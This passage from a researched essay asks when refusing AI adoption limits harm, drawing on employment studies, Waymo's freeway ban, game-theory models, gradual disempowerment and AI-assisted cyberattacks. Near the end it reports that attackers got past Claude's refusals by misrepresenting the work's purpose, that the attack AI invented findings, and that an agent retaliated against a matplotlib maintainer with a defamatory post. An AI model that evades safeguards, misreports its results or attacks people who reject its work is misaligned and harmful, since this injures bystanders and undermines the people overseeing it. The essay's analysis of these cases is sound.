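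Adjusting for education reduced the gap to 9.1 points, with a wide margin of error. Perhaps demand for young graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may have weakened it, since language models are good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach. The payroll data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. In a summary of the new results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same researchers add that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

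ADP's records also do not show which employers use AI. If young people are losing jobs because of AI adoption, the losses should appear at the firms that adopted it. Humlum and Vestergaard checked this by linking their survey answers to Danish government records of earnings, hours and employment, and comparing adopters with non-adopters before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and they could rule out any larger than 2%. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use accounted for no more of the decline than the others did.

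This is strong evidence against large early effects, in a country where employers can hire and dismiss people almost as easily as in the United States. But it covers only two years and mostly concerns chatbots, which are less able than current agents to complete a whole piece of work. The comparison group also used AI, since about two in five workers had used chatbots even where employers took no initiative. And comparing adopters with non-adopters would not detect a reduction in hiring that was the same everywhere.

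Firms that adopt early may also differ from the rest. In Raymond and Dillon's data, early adopters of Copilot were hiring more people than other firms even before it existed. To account for this, Raymond and Dillon used the timing of contract reviews. GitHub's business customers review their contracts on a regular schedule, and a review is a convenient time to add a product because the lawyers and purchasing staff are already involved. The schedules predated Copilot, so whether a firm's first review after the launch came early or late should have been unrelated to its hiring plans.

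A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still awaiting review. Among firms that adopted because of the review, Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot reduced technical hiring by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not change, and neither did departures. As a check, they looked at reviews before Copilot's launch and at the hiring of non-technical staff such as accountants, and found no effect in either case.

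Of these studies, this one makes the best case that adoption itself reduces hiring. Its scale is modest, since 16 fewer hires a quarter is less than 0.2% of the average firm's 8,000 employees, and total technical employment had not measurably changed after a year. The results concern one tool at large firms up to June 2025. They do not show whether rejected applicants found similar work at smaller companies. Nor was AI the only reason that hiring fell. Firms that never adopted Copilot also cut back, with their average monthly hiring rate dropping from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 to wider economic conditions. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.)

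The Danish and Copilot studies do not necessarily contradict each other. A manager encouraging chatbot use is a smaller step than a firm buying a coding assistant for most of its programmers, and the Copilot effect was concentrated in one kind of junior job. Other firm-level research disagrees. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites one study that links adoption to slower junior hiring and another that links Copilot to more entry-level hiring of software engineers. The second result could arise because growing firms adopt first, a problem that Raymond and Dillon's design avoids.

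Unemployment figures show less sign of displacement than the hiring data. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined US survey data for June to August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. Graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees, even after counting people who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployed. These results are compatible with less hiring in exposed occupations if graduates took other jobs, perhaps worse ones.

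Asking workers directly is even less likely to reveal the problem, because a question about lost jobs misses people who were never hired. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 US workers, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement.

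### Whose refusal counts?

These studies suggest that AI displaces workers through employers' decisions. Raymond and Dillon's result is close to a test of this, because similar firms with access to the same product hired different numbers of people depending on when their purchasing staff happened to meet, and a firm that delayed buying Copilot by a year kept hiring juniors during that year.

Sometimes, though, workers decide to use AI without their employer. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to spread much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, argues that professionals' adoption of chatbots has "mostly bypassed institutions". It cites a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another, from 2024, in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. One of the group's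 writers, a doctor, describes colleagues typing in a treatment plan and asking whether the AI system can see anything wrong with it. In the group's view, Narayanan and Kapoor have looked only at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads.

Those surveys are old, and they measured whether people used AI, not whether they broke a rule by using it. A doctor who uses ChatGPT may have the hospital's permission, or the hospital may have no rule about it. In Denmark, only about 6% of employers prohibited chatbots, so most use that employers didn't initiate probably broke no rule. But the figures show that a hospital can decline to buy an AI system and still have staff who rely on one.

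Employees' unapproved use of AI has a limited direct effect on job losses. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still sees the patient, and an employee who finishes a report early has little reason to tell the manager that the job is unnecessary. To take over a whole job, a system generally needs access to the employer's records and permission to act on them, which an employee's private chatbot account doesn't provide. Unapproved use can still reduce hiring indirectly. If a team of eight uses AI to do the work of nine, its manager may not replace the next person who leaves, and may never learn why the team coped. The purchasing department had no chance to refuse the AI, but the job loss still required eight people to choose to use it and a manager to leave the vacancy unfilled.

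A firm's refusal to adopt AI may not save its own staff's jobs either. If an AI-run start-up took an established insurer's customers, the insurer's clerks would lose their jobs because of somebody else's decision. In a similar caveat, Raymond and Dillon note that if adopters grow at their competitors' expense, the effect on the whole market could be worse than the effect inside the adopting firms.

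If one AI-run insurer could serve an entire country, that firm's choice would be enough to eliminate an insurance occupation, even if every other employer refused to use AI. The pathway would then be single-actor. Nothing in current employment data resembles this, and an insurer would need time to acquire the capital, licences and millions of customers required. For now, the loss of an occupation still depends on many employers adopting AI, but fewer would be needed as each became able to serve more of the market.

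Jobs can disappear even before anyone adopts AI. An employer that expects AI to do junior work in two years may stop recruiting juniors today. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list such anticipation as one reason that comparing adopters with non-adopters can mislead. It is also one possible explanation for the Danish pattern, in which early-career employment fell but adopters did not contribute disproportionately to the fall. Another is that AI had little to do with it. If anticipation is the cause, the harm still depends on many employers' choices, but those choices are about hiring rather than adoption, and they could rest on a mistaken forecast.

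The people who lose out make hardly any of these choices. Existing employees have some influence, since they can decline to use a tool or use it badly, and the Danish survey suggests that their enthusiasm affects how far it spreads. Evidence from both ADP and Copilot suggests that their jobs are also relatively safe. The harm falls mainly on applicants for junior posts, who have no say in whether a firm buys AI and usually no way of knowing that it did. According to Irwin and Brown, the Burning Glass researchers also worry that these young workers will miss the experience they need for senior jobs. An employer that regretted its decision could resume hiring juniors the next year, but the people it had turned away would be a year behind.

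## When does the power to refuse AI hold harm back?

The power to refuse AI protects people only if those who hold it can use it without losing too much themselves. In November 2026 a regulator took one company's driverless cars off California's freeways within a week of an incident, which did little harm to anyone but the company. Competing firms may find it much harder to refuse AI, even when they all expect adopting it to leave them worse off.

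### Safety concerns and slow adoption

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly in the fields where mistakes are most serious. Their main evidence is a list they compiled of about 50 machine learning systems used to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether they will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems use regression and other statistical techniques that are decades old. Few use more complex methods, and none use transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to test a model for every situation it will be used in if nobody fully understands how it works.

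Self-driving cars are another of their examples. Better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the technology again. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself, went through a similar cycle in a few hours. The cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely make each round of testing much larger than the one before.

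Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Epic's sepsis tool, described earlier. A 2021 study of more than 38,000 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan found that it missed two thirds of cases. Patient Safety Solutions, a medical safety website, reports that the tool raised alerts on 18% of all patients, and that only 12% of those patients had sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. The team considered this definition imprecise and of little use to doctors, but did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

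The tool shows how testing can fail, but hospitals were not slow to adopt it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that Epic released it in 2018 and that hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Health systems commonly install such tools without first checking them on their own patients. Safety concerns encouraged adoption, since sepsis is a leading cause of death in hospitals and medical guidelines strongly recommend screening for it. The original tool used a form of regression, which is an old method, and it still failed.

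Epic released a second version in 2022 that used a more complex method and addressed earlier criticisms. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. When each version was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. The new version still flagged roughly four to eight patients for each one who had sepsis. The test also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because they began in the first hour, before a blood count was available.

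According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original. Some may have had good reasons, such as the cost of switching or better results with their own patients. Outside criticism seems to have led to a better product, but many buyers did not act on that criticism.

### California's freeway ban

A regulator's refusal had a quicker effect on Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes a widely shared video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow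 it down.

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar it from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's vehicles had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The ban will stay in force until the company shows that it has fixed the problem, and the department has given no timetable.

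This was the second attempt to solve the problem. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV cited restrictions and corrective measures that followed similar incidents on 18 May. According to Potter, Waymo paused freeway rides that month and in June filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. It resumed freeway service later in the year, and the incursions happened again.

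Waymo kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets in California and kept testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. But it also suspended driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority.

Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, so the DMV acted on near misses. Waymo also had a good safety record. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an independent study covering roughly 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. If the DMV had banned every Waymo journey and passengers had switched to cars with human drivers, there might have been more crashes. But an average over millions of miles is little evidence about one recurring fault, and the DMV was able to refuse the use where the fault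 was dangerous while allowing the rest.

Like the Uber crash described earlier, a Waymo car hitting a road worker would be close to a single-actor harm. A regulator could still prevent it, because Waymo needs a permit and obeys its terms. Waymo also had commercial reasons to be more cautious than California's order required. The company already operates in 15 cities and enters new ones in stages, starting with closed-course trials (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A fatal crash in Phoenix during the California ban could have put that whole expansion at risk.

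### When competitors adopt anyway

California did not have to rely on Waymo's self-restraint. Refusal is harder when it depends on the choices of competing firms. Suppose two insurers are each deciding whether to hand their claims work to an AI system. The table gives made-up figures for their yearly profits, in millions, for each combination of choices.

| | Firm B refuses | Firm B adopts |
|---|---|---|
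| **Firm A refuses** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 12 |
| **Firm A adopts** | A earns 12, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If firm B refuses AI, firm A earns 12 by adopting it and 10 by refusing. If B adopts, A earns 6 by adopting and 4 by refusing. A therefore earns 2 more by adopting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both adopt and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had refused. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both firms are free to refuse and can foresee this outcome, but a firm that refused alone would earn 4 instead of 6.

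*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) formally models one way this could happen. Workers are also customers, so when firms replace them with AI and nothing makes up for their lost wages, spending falls across the economy. A firm that automates keeps all the savings but bears only part of the fall in spending, and its competitors bear the rest. In the table, the first firm to adopt gains 2 while its rival loses 6, so a single owner of both firms would refuse to adopt. The model also includes the difficulty of fitting AI into a business, which makes each successive task harder to automate. Without that difficulty, every firm replaces its entire workforce, even though all would earn higher profits if they held back together.

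The model is deliberately simple, and current evidence does not show an economy in this position. The employment records discussed earlier suggest that firms are hiring fewer juniors, but not that lost wages are noticeably reducing firms' sales. Adoption may also leave firms better off. If the two insurers earned 11 each when both adopted, they would have no reason to want to stop, even if their clerks lost their jobs.

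Two firms that compete for many years might escape the dilemma by themselves. Each could refuse AI until the other adopts it, then adopt it permanently. If a firm values each year's profit at a fraction d of the previous year's, refusing forever is worth 10/(1 − d). Adopting first is worth 12 in the first year and 6 a year after that, or 12 + 6d/(1 − d) in total. Refusing is at least as good when d is ⅓ or more, which would be true of any firm not desperate for cash.

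Restraint depends on firms noticing when a competitor adopts AI. If they take k years to notice and respond, the firm that adopted first earns 12 in each of those years, and the condition becomes d^k ≥ ⅓. Restraint can survive a delay of ten years if d is 0.9, but only three if d is 0.7. A firm close to bankruptcy has a low d, because it may not be around to collect later profits. An understanding is also much harder to maintain among hundreds of firms than between two, especially when a start-up can enter the market with AI from its first day. A formal agreement not to adopt might break competition law.

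A government could change the payoffs instead. If it charged every adopter 3 a year, a firm that adopted alone would earn 9 instead of 12, and one that adopted alongside its rival would earn 3 instead of 6. Refusing would then be the better choice in both cases, as it would be with any charge above 2. But if the charge applied only to A, A would refuse, B would adopt, and A would earn 4, which is less than the 6 it earned with no rule. B's customers would still be dealing with an AI system. Countries face this problem when they regulate their own firms but not foreign competitors.

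### Gradual disempowerment

In the two-firm example, the firms are as able to refuse AI in the tenth year as in the first. But *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that adoption across a whole society could weaken people's ability to refuse. The paper does not assume that any AI system tries to seize power. It describes in more detail what the first section called passive loss of control.

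The argument starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need people's help. A company needs staff and customers. A government needs taxes, officials, soldiers and enough consent to govern. Films, news and ideas need people to make them and pass them on. Most of these institutions have never had to choose between serving people and succeeding, because they could not succeed without that help.

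In one scenario, AI becomes cheaper or better than people in role after role, and institutions that use it out-compete those that don't. In the economy, people lose their jobs and then their part in business decisions. A strike has little force if the employer can run the business without the strikers. In culture, AI systems produce a growing share of what people read, watch and talk to, and may exploit human weaknesses to hold people's attention. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the political result as a state that AI administers effectively, but in which citizens have no democratic means of taking part.

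These changes could reinforce one another. People who have lost economic importance have less influence over the government that might have protected their jobs. A government that depends less on its citizens has less reason to care whether they are well informed. By the time most people want to reverse the process, they may no longer be able to, so Kulveit and colleagues regard the outcome as effectively irreversible.

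*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this with states that live on oil revenue. A government that earns most of its money from oil rather than its citizens' work has less reason to look after them. If AI replaced most workers, a government would likewise raise most of its revenue by taxing AI capital. The comparison is useful but overstated. The paper claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, but one of its examples is Saudi Arabia, where most citizens do not. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that the strength of a country's institutions when the new revenue arrives matters as much as where the money comes from.

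Every step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on adoption, because someone has to choose to replace workers with AI, commission AI-made content or automate a government office. The Danish and US employment studies discussed earlier found little displacement of existing workers, so the process has hardly begun even in the economy, where it should be easiest to measure. The argument is a forecast based on incentives, and it holds only if AI becomes a substitute for people in nearly all the roles that give them leverage. If people remained essential in a few important roles, they could use those to bargain over the rest.

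### Governments and armed forces

Losing such roles would matter most in government. Officials who receive an unlawful order can ignore it, delay it or tell a journalist, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler who replaces them with AI systems removes all of these chances to resist at once. Government adoption therefore differs from an insurer's, even if both buy the same model, because the people a government replaces are also a check on how it uses its power.

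Military competition also resembles the two-firm game. Jedlička notes that the current US administration sees AI as critical to the country's continued military dominance, while China is putting vast state resources into AI research, partly for military purposes. Each government may prefer that neither side hand military decisions to AI, but still fear being the only one to hold back. No higher authority can charge both of them for adopting it.

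A dispute in early 2026 showed how this affects suppliers. The US Department of Defense used Anthropic's models under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company later challenged the designation in court. Within hours of the president's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks.

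Anthropic's refusal therefore did not keep advanced AI out of the department's classified work. Like the firm in the table that refuses alone, Anthropic lost business to a competitor. The refusal may still have achieved something. OpenAI said its own agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. If those terms have the same practical effect as Anthropic's, the department ended up with a different supplier and similar limits. Whether they do depends on how OpenAI and the department interpret the contract, and outsiders have little chance of checking how anyone uses a model on a classified network.

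The dispute also shows how a supplier's refusal differs from an adopter's. The department wanted the technology and had several companies to choose from, so one company's refusal could affect the terms and timing but probably not the decision to adopt. Congress could have passed a law that bound the department whichever supplier the department chose.

### Reasons the process might stop

Careless adopters often suffer for it. Waymo lost freeway business in five markets because of mistakes that hurt nobody. If an insurer's AI system paid fraudulent claims or rejected valid ones, the insurer would face losses, lawsuits and departing customers. In the two-firm example, an expected cost of more than 2 a year would make refusal the better choice, even without government help. Firms would then wait until the system was reliable.

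The power to refuse AI holds harm back less well when the harm falls on someone other than the adopter. When a sepsis tool misses a case, it is the patient who may die, though the hospital may have to pay compensation. In gradual disempowerment, the adopter may not be harmed, because the harm can occur even when its system works perfectly. A company that automates its accounts without a single error still makes its former accountants less important to the economy. More reliable systems would speed this up by removing a reason to delay adoption.

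Institutions also change in response to new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices in which automated high-speed trading may have played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. California has also adapted its rules for driverless cars. Sierra Daily News reports that local emergency officials can now declare a temporary zone that the cars must leave or stay out of, and a company that doesn't comply may have its permit restricted or suspended. The state also introduced broader data reporting and new standards for the staff who support the cars remotely.

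Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out opposition. They include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so they describe a society that slides towards disaster without much resistance. In practice, people form opinions about what is happening to them and organise. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Workers, voters and politicians might be able to refuse AI together even if none of them could do so alone.

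That is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would progress smoothly, but opposition can fail, and Jedlička does not predict that it will succeed. The same paper suggests that the expectation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause the run that ruins it. A government that expects unrest might automate its police sooner. People also have more bargaining power if they organise while employers still need them than if they wait until they have been replaced.

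*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states could lose their incentive to serve citizens whose work is no longer valuable. But it finds little reason to think that the people who run the leading governments and AI companies would also lose control, unless their AI systems were misaligned. On this view, the danger is that a small number of officials, executives and owners end up with most of the power.

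Formal authority does not always bring real control. Much of British government happens in the King's name, but the King does not make the decisions. AI systems that serve an institution's interests could similarly leave its human leaders with little to decide. Leaders also compete with one another, so if a state that lets AI make its decisions becomes stronger than one whose leaders make their own, both sets of leaders face the choice in the table.

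Neither side has shown which outcome is more likely, and most citizens would lose their influence in both. The difference matters more for prevention, because a few hundred people who still hold power can change course, and others can try to persuade or remove them, while there may be no one able to decide to stop if nobody holds power.

A tax on the use of AI, as in the token-tax proposal, could work against the process from the start by giving employers a reason to keep people and giving governments revenue to replace taxes on wages. Its supporters want governments to pass it while they still depend on citizens enough to want to. But a tax in one country has the same weakness as the charge on Firm A. The revenue could also make a government more dependent on AI, since the government would collect more as AI did more of the work.

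### What decides whether refusal works

The table below compares four uses of AI by whether people can see the harm, trace it to someone's decision, reverse the adoption, and find a body able to bind every competitor. The entries are judgements based on the cases above.

| Use of AI | Visible harm? | Traceable to a decision? | Reversible? | Can one body bind all competitors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
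| Driverless cars on California freeways | Yes, often on video | Yes, to one company | Yes, within days | Yes, inside the state |
| Sepsis prediction in hospitals | Only by studying patient records | Partly | Yes, with some disruption | Perhaps, through medical regulation |
| AI in place of junior office staff | Rarely | Hardly ever | At first, but less so over time | Only within one country |
| AI in military decisions | Often secret | Often disputed | Difficult while rivals keep it | No |

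People can most easily refuse an AI system when the harm it causes looks unusual. Anyone who watched the video could tell that the Waymo had done something wrong. But a patient whose sepsis the tool missed looks like any other patient who became very ill, and only a study of 38,000 hospitalisations established how often the tool failed. A graduate who never gets an interview learns even less about why. Better reporting could make some of these harms visible, which is one advantage of California's new data requirements.

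When harm can be traced to a decision, a regulator has something specific to forbid. The DMV could name the company, the roads and the fault. If an occupation shrinks because thousands of managers each left a job unfilled, no single manager did anything a regulator would want to ban. A government can still respond with taxes or support for workers, but those measures affect every employer, including those that caused no harm, so they meet more opposition.

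How much a late refusal can achieve depends on how easily adoption can be reversed. If both insurers in the example have already adopted AI, going back to human clerks together would raise each one's annual profit from 6 to 10. But if hiring and training the clerks again cost each firm 20, it would take five years to recover the expense, and managers who expected to leave sooner might not bother. The cost would be even higher if nobody still knew how to do the work.

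A binding authority matters most when competition is intense and least when adopters suffer the consequences of their own mistakes. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in Arizona, Florida and Texas without an order from California, because it had its own reasons to avoid another incident. Two rival armed forces would probably need a treaty with inspections before either trusted the other to hold back.

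These conditions can also change as adoption spreads. California could ban Waymo from its freeways with little disruption because almost everyone on them was still driving themselves. If most Californians had given up their cars and relied on driverless taxis to get to work, the same order would have stranded them, and the DMV would have had to weigh that disruption against the danger to construction workers.

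## Can one person's use of AI harm people who never chose to use it?

Waymo has to apply for permits, but someone who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers doesn't need anyone's permission. Refusing to buy AI doesn't protect the hospital, because on a single-actor pathway only the attacker has to choose to use it.

Other people can still hinder the attacker. A company that runs the model on its own servers can close the attacker's account. Potential victims can secure their computers, though this takes work and often depends on many other organisations doing the same.

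### Break-ins by people using AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented early case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built an attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and aimed it at roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

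Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing their findings and approving the attack. The attackers chose the targets. After the AI began work, they alone decided when to move from studying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. The model had been trained to refuse harmful work, but the attackers got around this by misrepresenting the work's purpose.

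The AI also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything, which slowed them down, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders could check very little of this account. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that would have helped other defenders look for the same attackers. It inferred the AI's share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but didn't explain how it turned these into a percentage. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that it was hard to believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it sells AI and advised security teams to try AI for defence.

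Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more detail about later cases, including technical traces for several groups. The table shows four of the operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Who ran it | Targets | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, probably linked to the state | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records |
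| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data from an education company, citizen records from a government agency and access to a retailer's live systems |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Software suppliers, an airline, an energy company and others | Data belonging to thousands of the suppliers' customers, which the criminals used for extortion |
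| One French-speaking hacktivist | European political parties, media and think tanks | Control of at least four websites and about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions |

In these operations, people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole, but they left more of the work in between to the AI. The Russian-speaking group's agents reworked its tools whenever security products began to detect them. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and they include only people it caught, so they do not show typical misuse.

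The cases of the students and the lone hacktivist suggest that attackers need less expertise than they used to. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Technical skill no longer separated low-risk users from high-risk ones, and the ability to organise AI agents mattered more. If more people can carry out a serious attack, it is more likely that at least one will try, even if nearly everyone else behaves well.

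In November 2026 Google described an attack that needed even less human involvement. Its analysts believe this was the first intrusion in which no person took part at any stage, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). The system turned software makers' newly published fixes into attacks, and the stolen data suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. People still decided to build the system and switch it on, and as long as they can also switch it off, this remains a single-actor pathway.

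The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports on the first five attacks using AI agents that Switzerland has confirmed. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. That is a much higher rate than a handful out of 30, but the rates are hard to compare because Anthropic could see failed attempts in its own logs, whereas governments are more likely to hear about attacks that worked.

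The speed of some attacks is clearer. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes a case, investigated by Microsoft, in which attackers compromised three servers at an internet provider within 13 minutes and gained access to subscriber records. A security team that took 15 minutes to respond to the first alert would have been too late to protect the servers.

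The public record of attacks using AI is growing quickly but is uneven. The online database *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to mid-November 2026 in which attackers used AI or credibly may have, 177 of them from 2026. It rates AI use as confirmed in 146 cases, but only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers. AI ran the attack by itself in 25 cases and assisted a person in 197. *AI Hacking Incidents* cautions that it counts published reports, so part of the increase could come from investigators looking harder for AI.

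Many of the people harmed had never dealt with the attackers' main targets. The Russian-speaking group broke into companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, then used that access to find guests with connections to Ukraine. A guest could not have known which company ran the Wi-Fi or how well it protected its systems. The software suppliers' customers had chosen a supplier, but they had no say in whether criminals used AI against it.

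Several groups stole the digital keys that businesses use to pay for AI services, then ran further attacks at the victims' expense. Businesses could have avoided this loss by not using AI, but they would still have had customer records, which were usually what the criminals wanted.

### An agent that nobody told to attack

A person can also cause harm without meaning to. In February 2026 an AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting program maintained by volunteers. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, rejected it because the project requires a person who understands the code to take responsibility for it. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting a personal fiefdom.

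The agent's anonymous owner later said that nobody had told the agent to write the post and that it worked with very little supervision. Outsiders cannot confirm this, and an owner who had ordered the attack would have reason to deny it. If the account is true, the owner chose to run the agent and to let it publish without approval, but not in order to hurt Shambaugh.

The harm was small compared with the theft of national identity records. But it shows unusually clearly that refusing AI may not protect someone, because Shambaugh's refusal of the agent's work prompted the attack. Shambaugh had no way to switch the agent off or find out who could. The owner could switch it off, so the pathway was single-actor even though the owner had no harmful purpose.

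### What changes when the weights are open

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can refuse any request. After detecting the 2025 spying campaign, Anthropic investigated it for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. The bans came too late for some victims, but they cut the attackers off from the model they had built their system around.

People can get around account bans by using stolen keys. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, and a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks. But the owner or provider can cancel a stolen key once somebody notices the theft. Access controls also kept one Russian-speaking criminal from reaching an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic counted more than a dozen methods the criminal tried, all of which failed.

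Publishing a model's weights removes these later chances to refuse. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own hardware, so the developer has no account to close and does not see the requests. It may never learn of an attack. It can release a safer version but cannot make anyone replace the old one. Users can also retrain an open model to weaken its refusals, so safeguards that depend on the model's own behaviour are less secure than on a developer's servers.

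The attack system that Google found used leading commercial models and models that its operators hosted themselves. If every commercial provider had banned the operators, they would still have had the models they hosted. Anthropic notes that anyone can download frameworks that reproduce much of the system behind the 2025 campaign. These frameworks can make a model more dangerous after its release, so a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to judge what people may later build around it as well as what it can do today.

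People who misuse open models still face obstacles. A large model needs expensive computers, and a cloud company that rents them out can turn a customer away if it discovers a harmful purpose. Police can arrest the operator. Open weights also help defenders. A hospital can use an open model to check its own systems without sending confidential data to another company, and no provider can cut off its access. Withholding the weights can therefore delay poorly funded defenders for longer than skilled attackers, as in Commey's model.

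Current incident data are a poor measure of how much attackers rely on open-weight models. *AI Hacking Incidents* names the model in only 119 of its 289 cases. Companies such as Anthropic can search their own logs for misuse and publish what they find, but nobody has equivalent logs for open-weight models running on private machines. Attackers may therefore rely on these models more than the published cases suggest.

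### Why defence depends on adoption

An attacker can act alone, but protection often depends on many organisations adopting a defence. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they called for "collective action" to protect hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure. Some signatories sell security products and stand to gain if people act on the warning, but their customers would still have to install the products.

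To repair a software flaw, somebody has to find it, the software's maker has to write and publish a fix (a patch), and the owner of each machine has to install it. Attackers may find the flaw before the maker does, in which case it is called a zero-day, or they may learn about it from the patch. Either way, a machine is exposed from the moment attackers can use the flaw until its owner installs the patch.

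A simple calculation shows how much the timing matters. Suppose owners take 30 days on average to install a patch and are equally likely to do it on any given day. After t days, a share e^(−t/30) of machines is still unpatched. If a working attack appears a days after the patch, the average machine is exposed for

30 × e^(−a/30) days

With a = 30, that is 11 days. If AI helps attackers cut a to 3, exposure rises to 27 days, even though owners install patches as fast as before. They would have to install them twice as fast, in 15 days on average, to bring exposure down to 12 days. If attackers find the flaw 20 days before the patch exists, exposure is 50 days, because no patch is available for the first 20. These numbers are illustrative, but defenders can fall behind in this way without becoming any slower.

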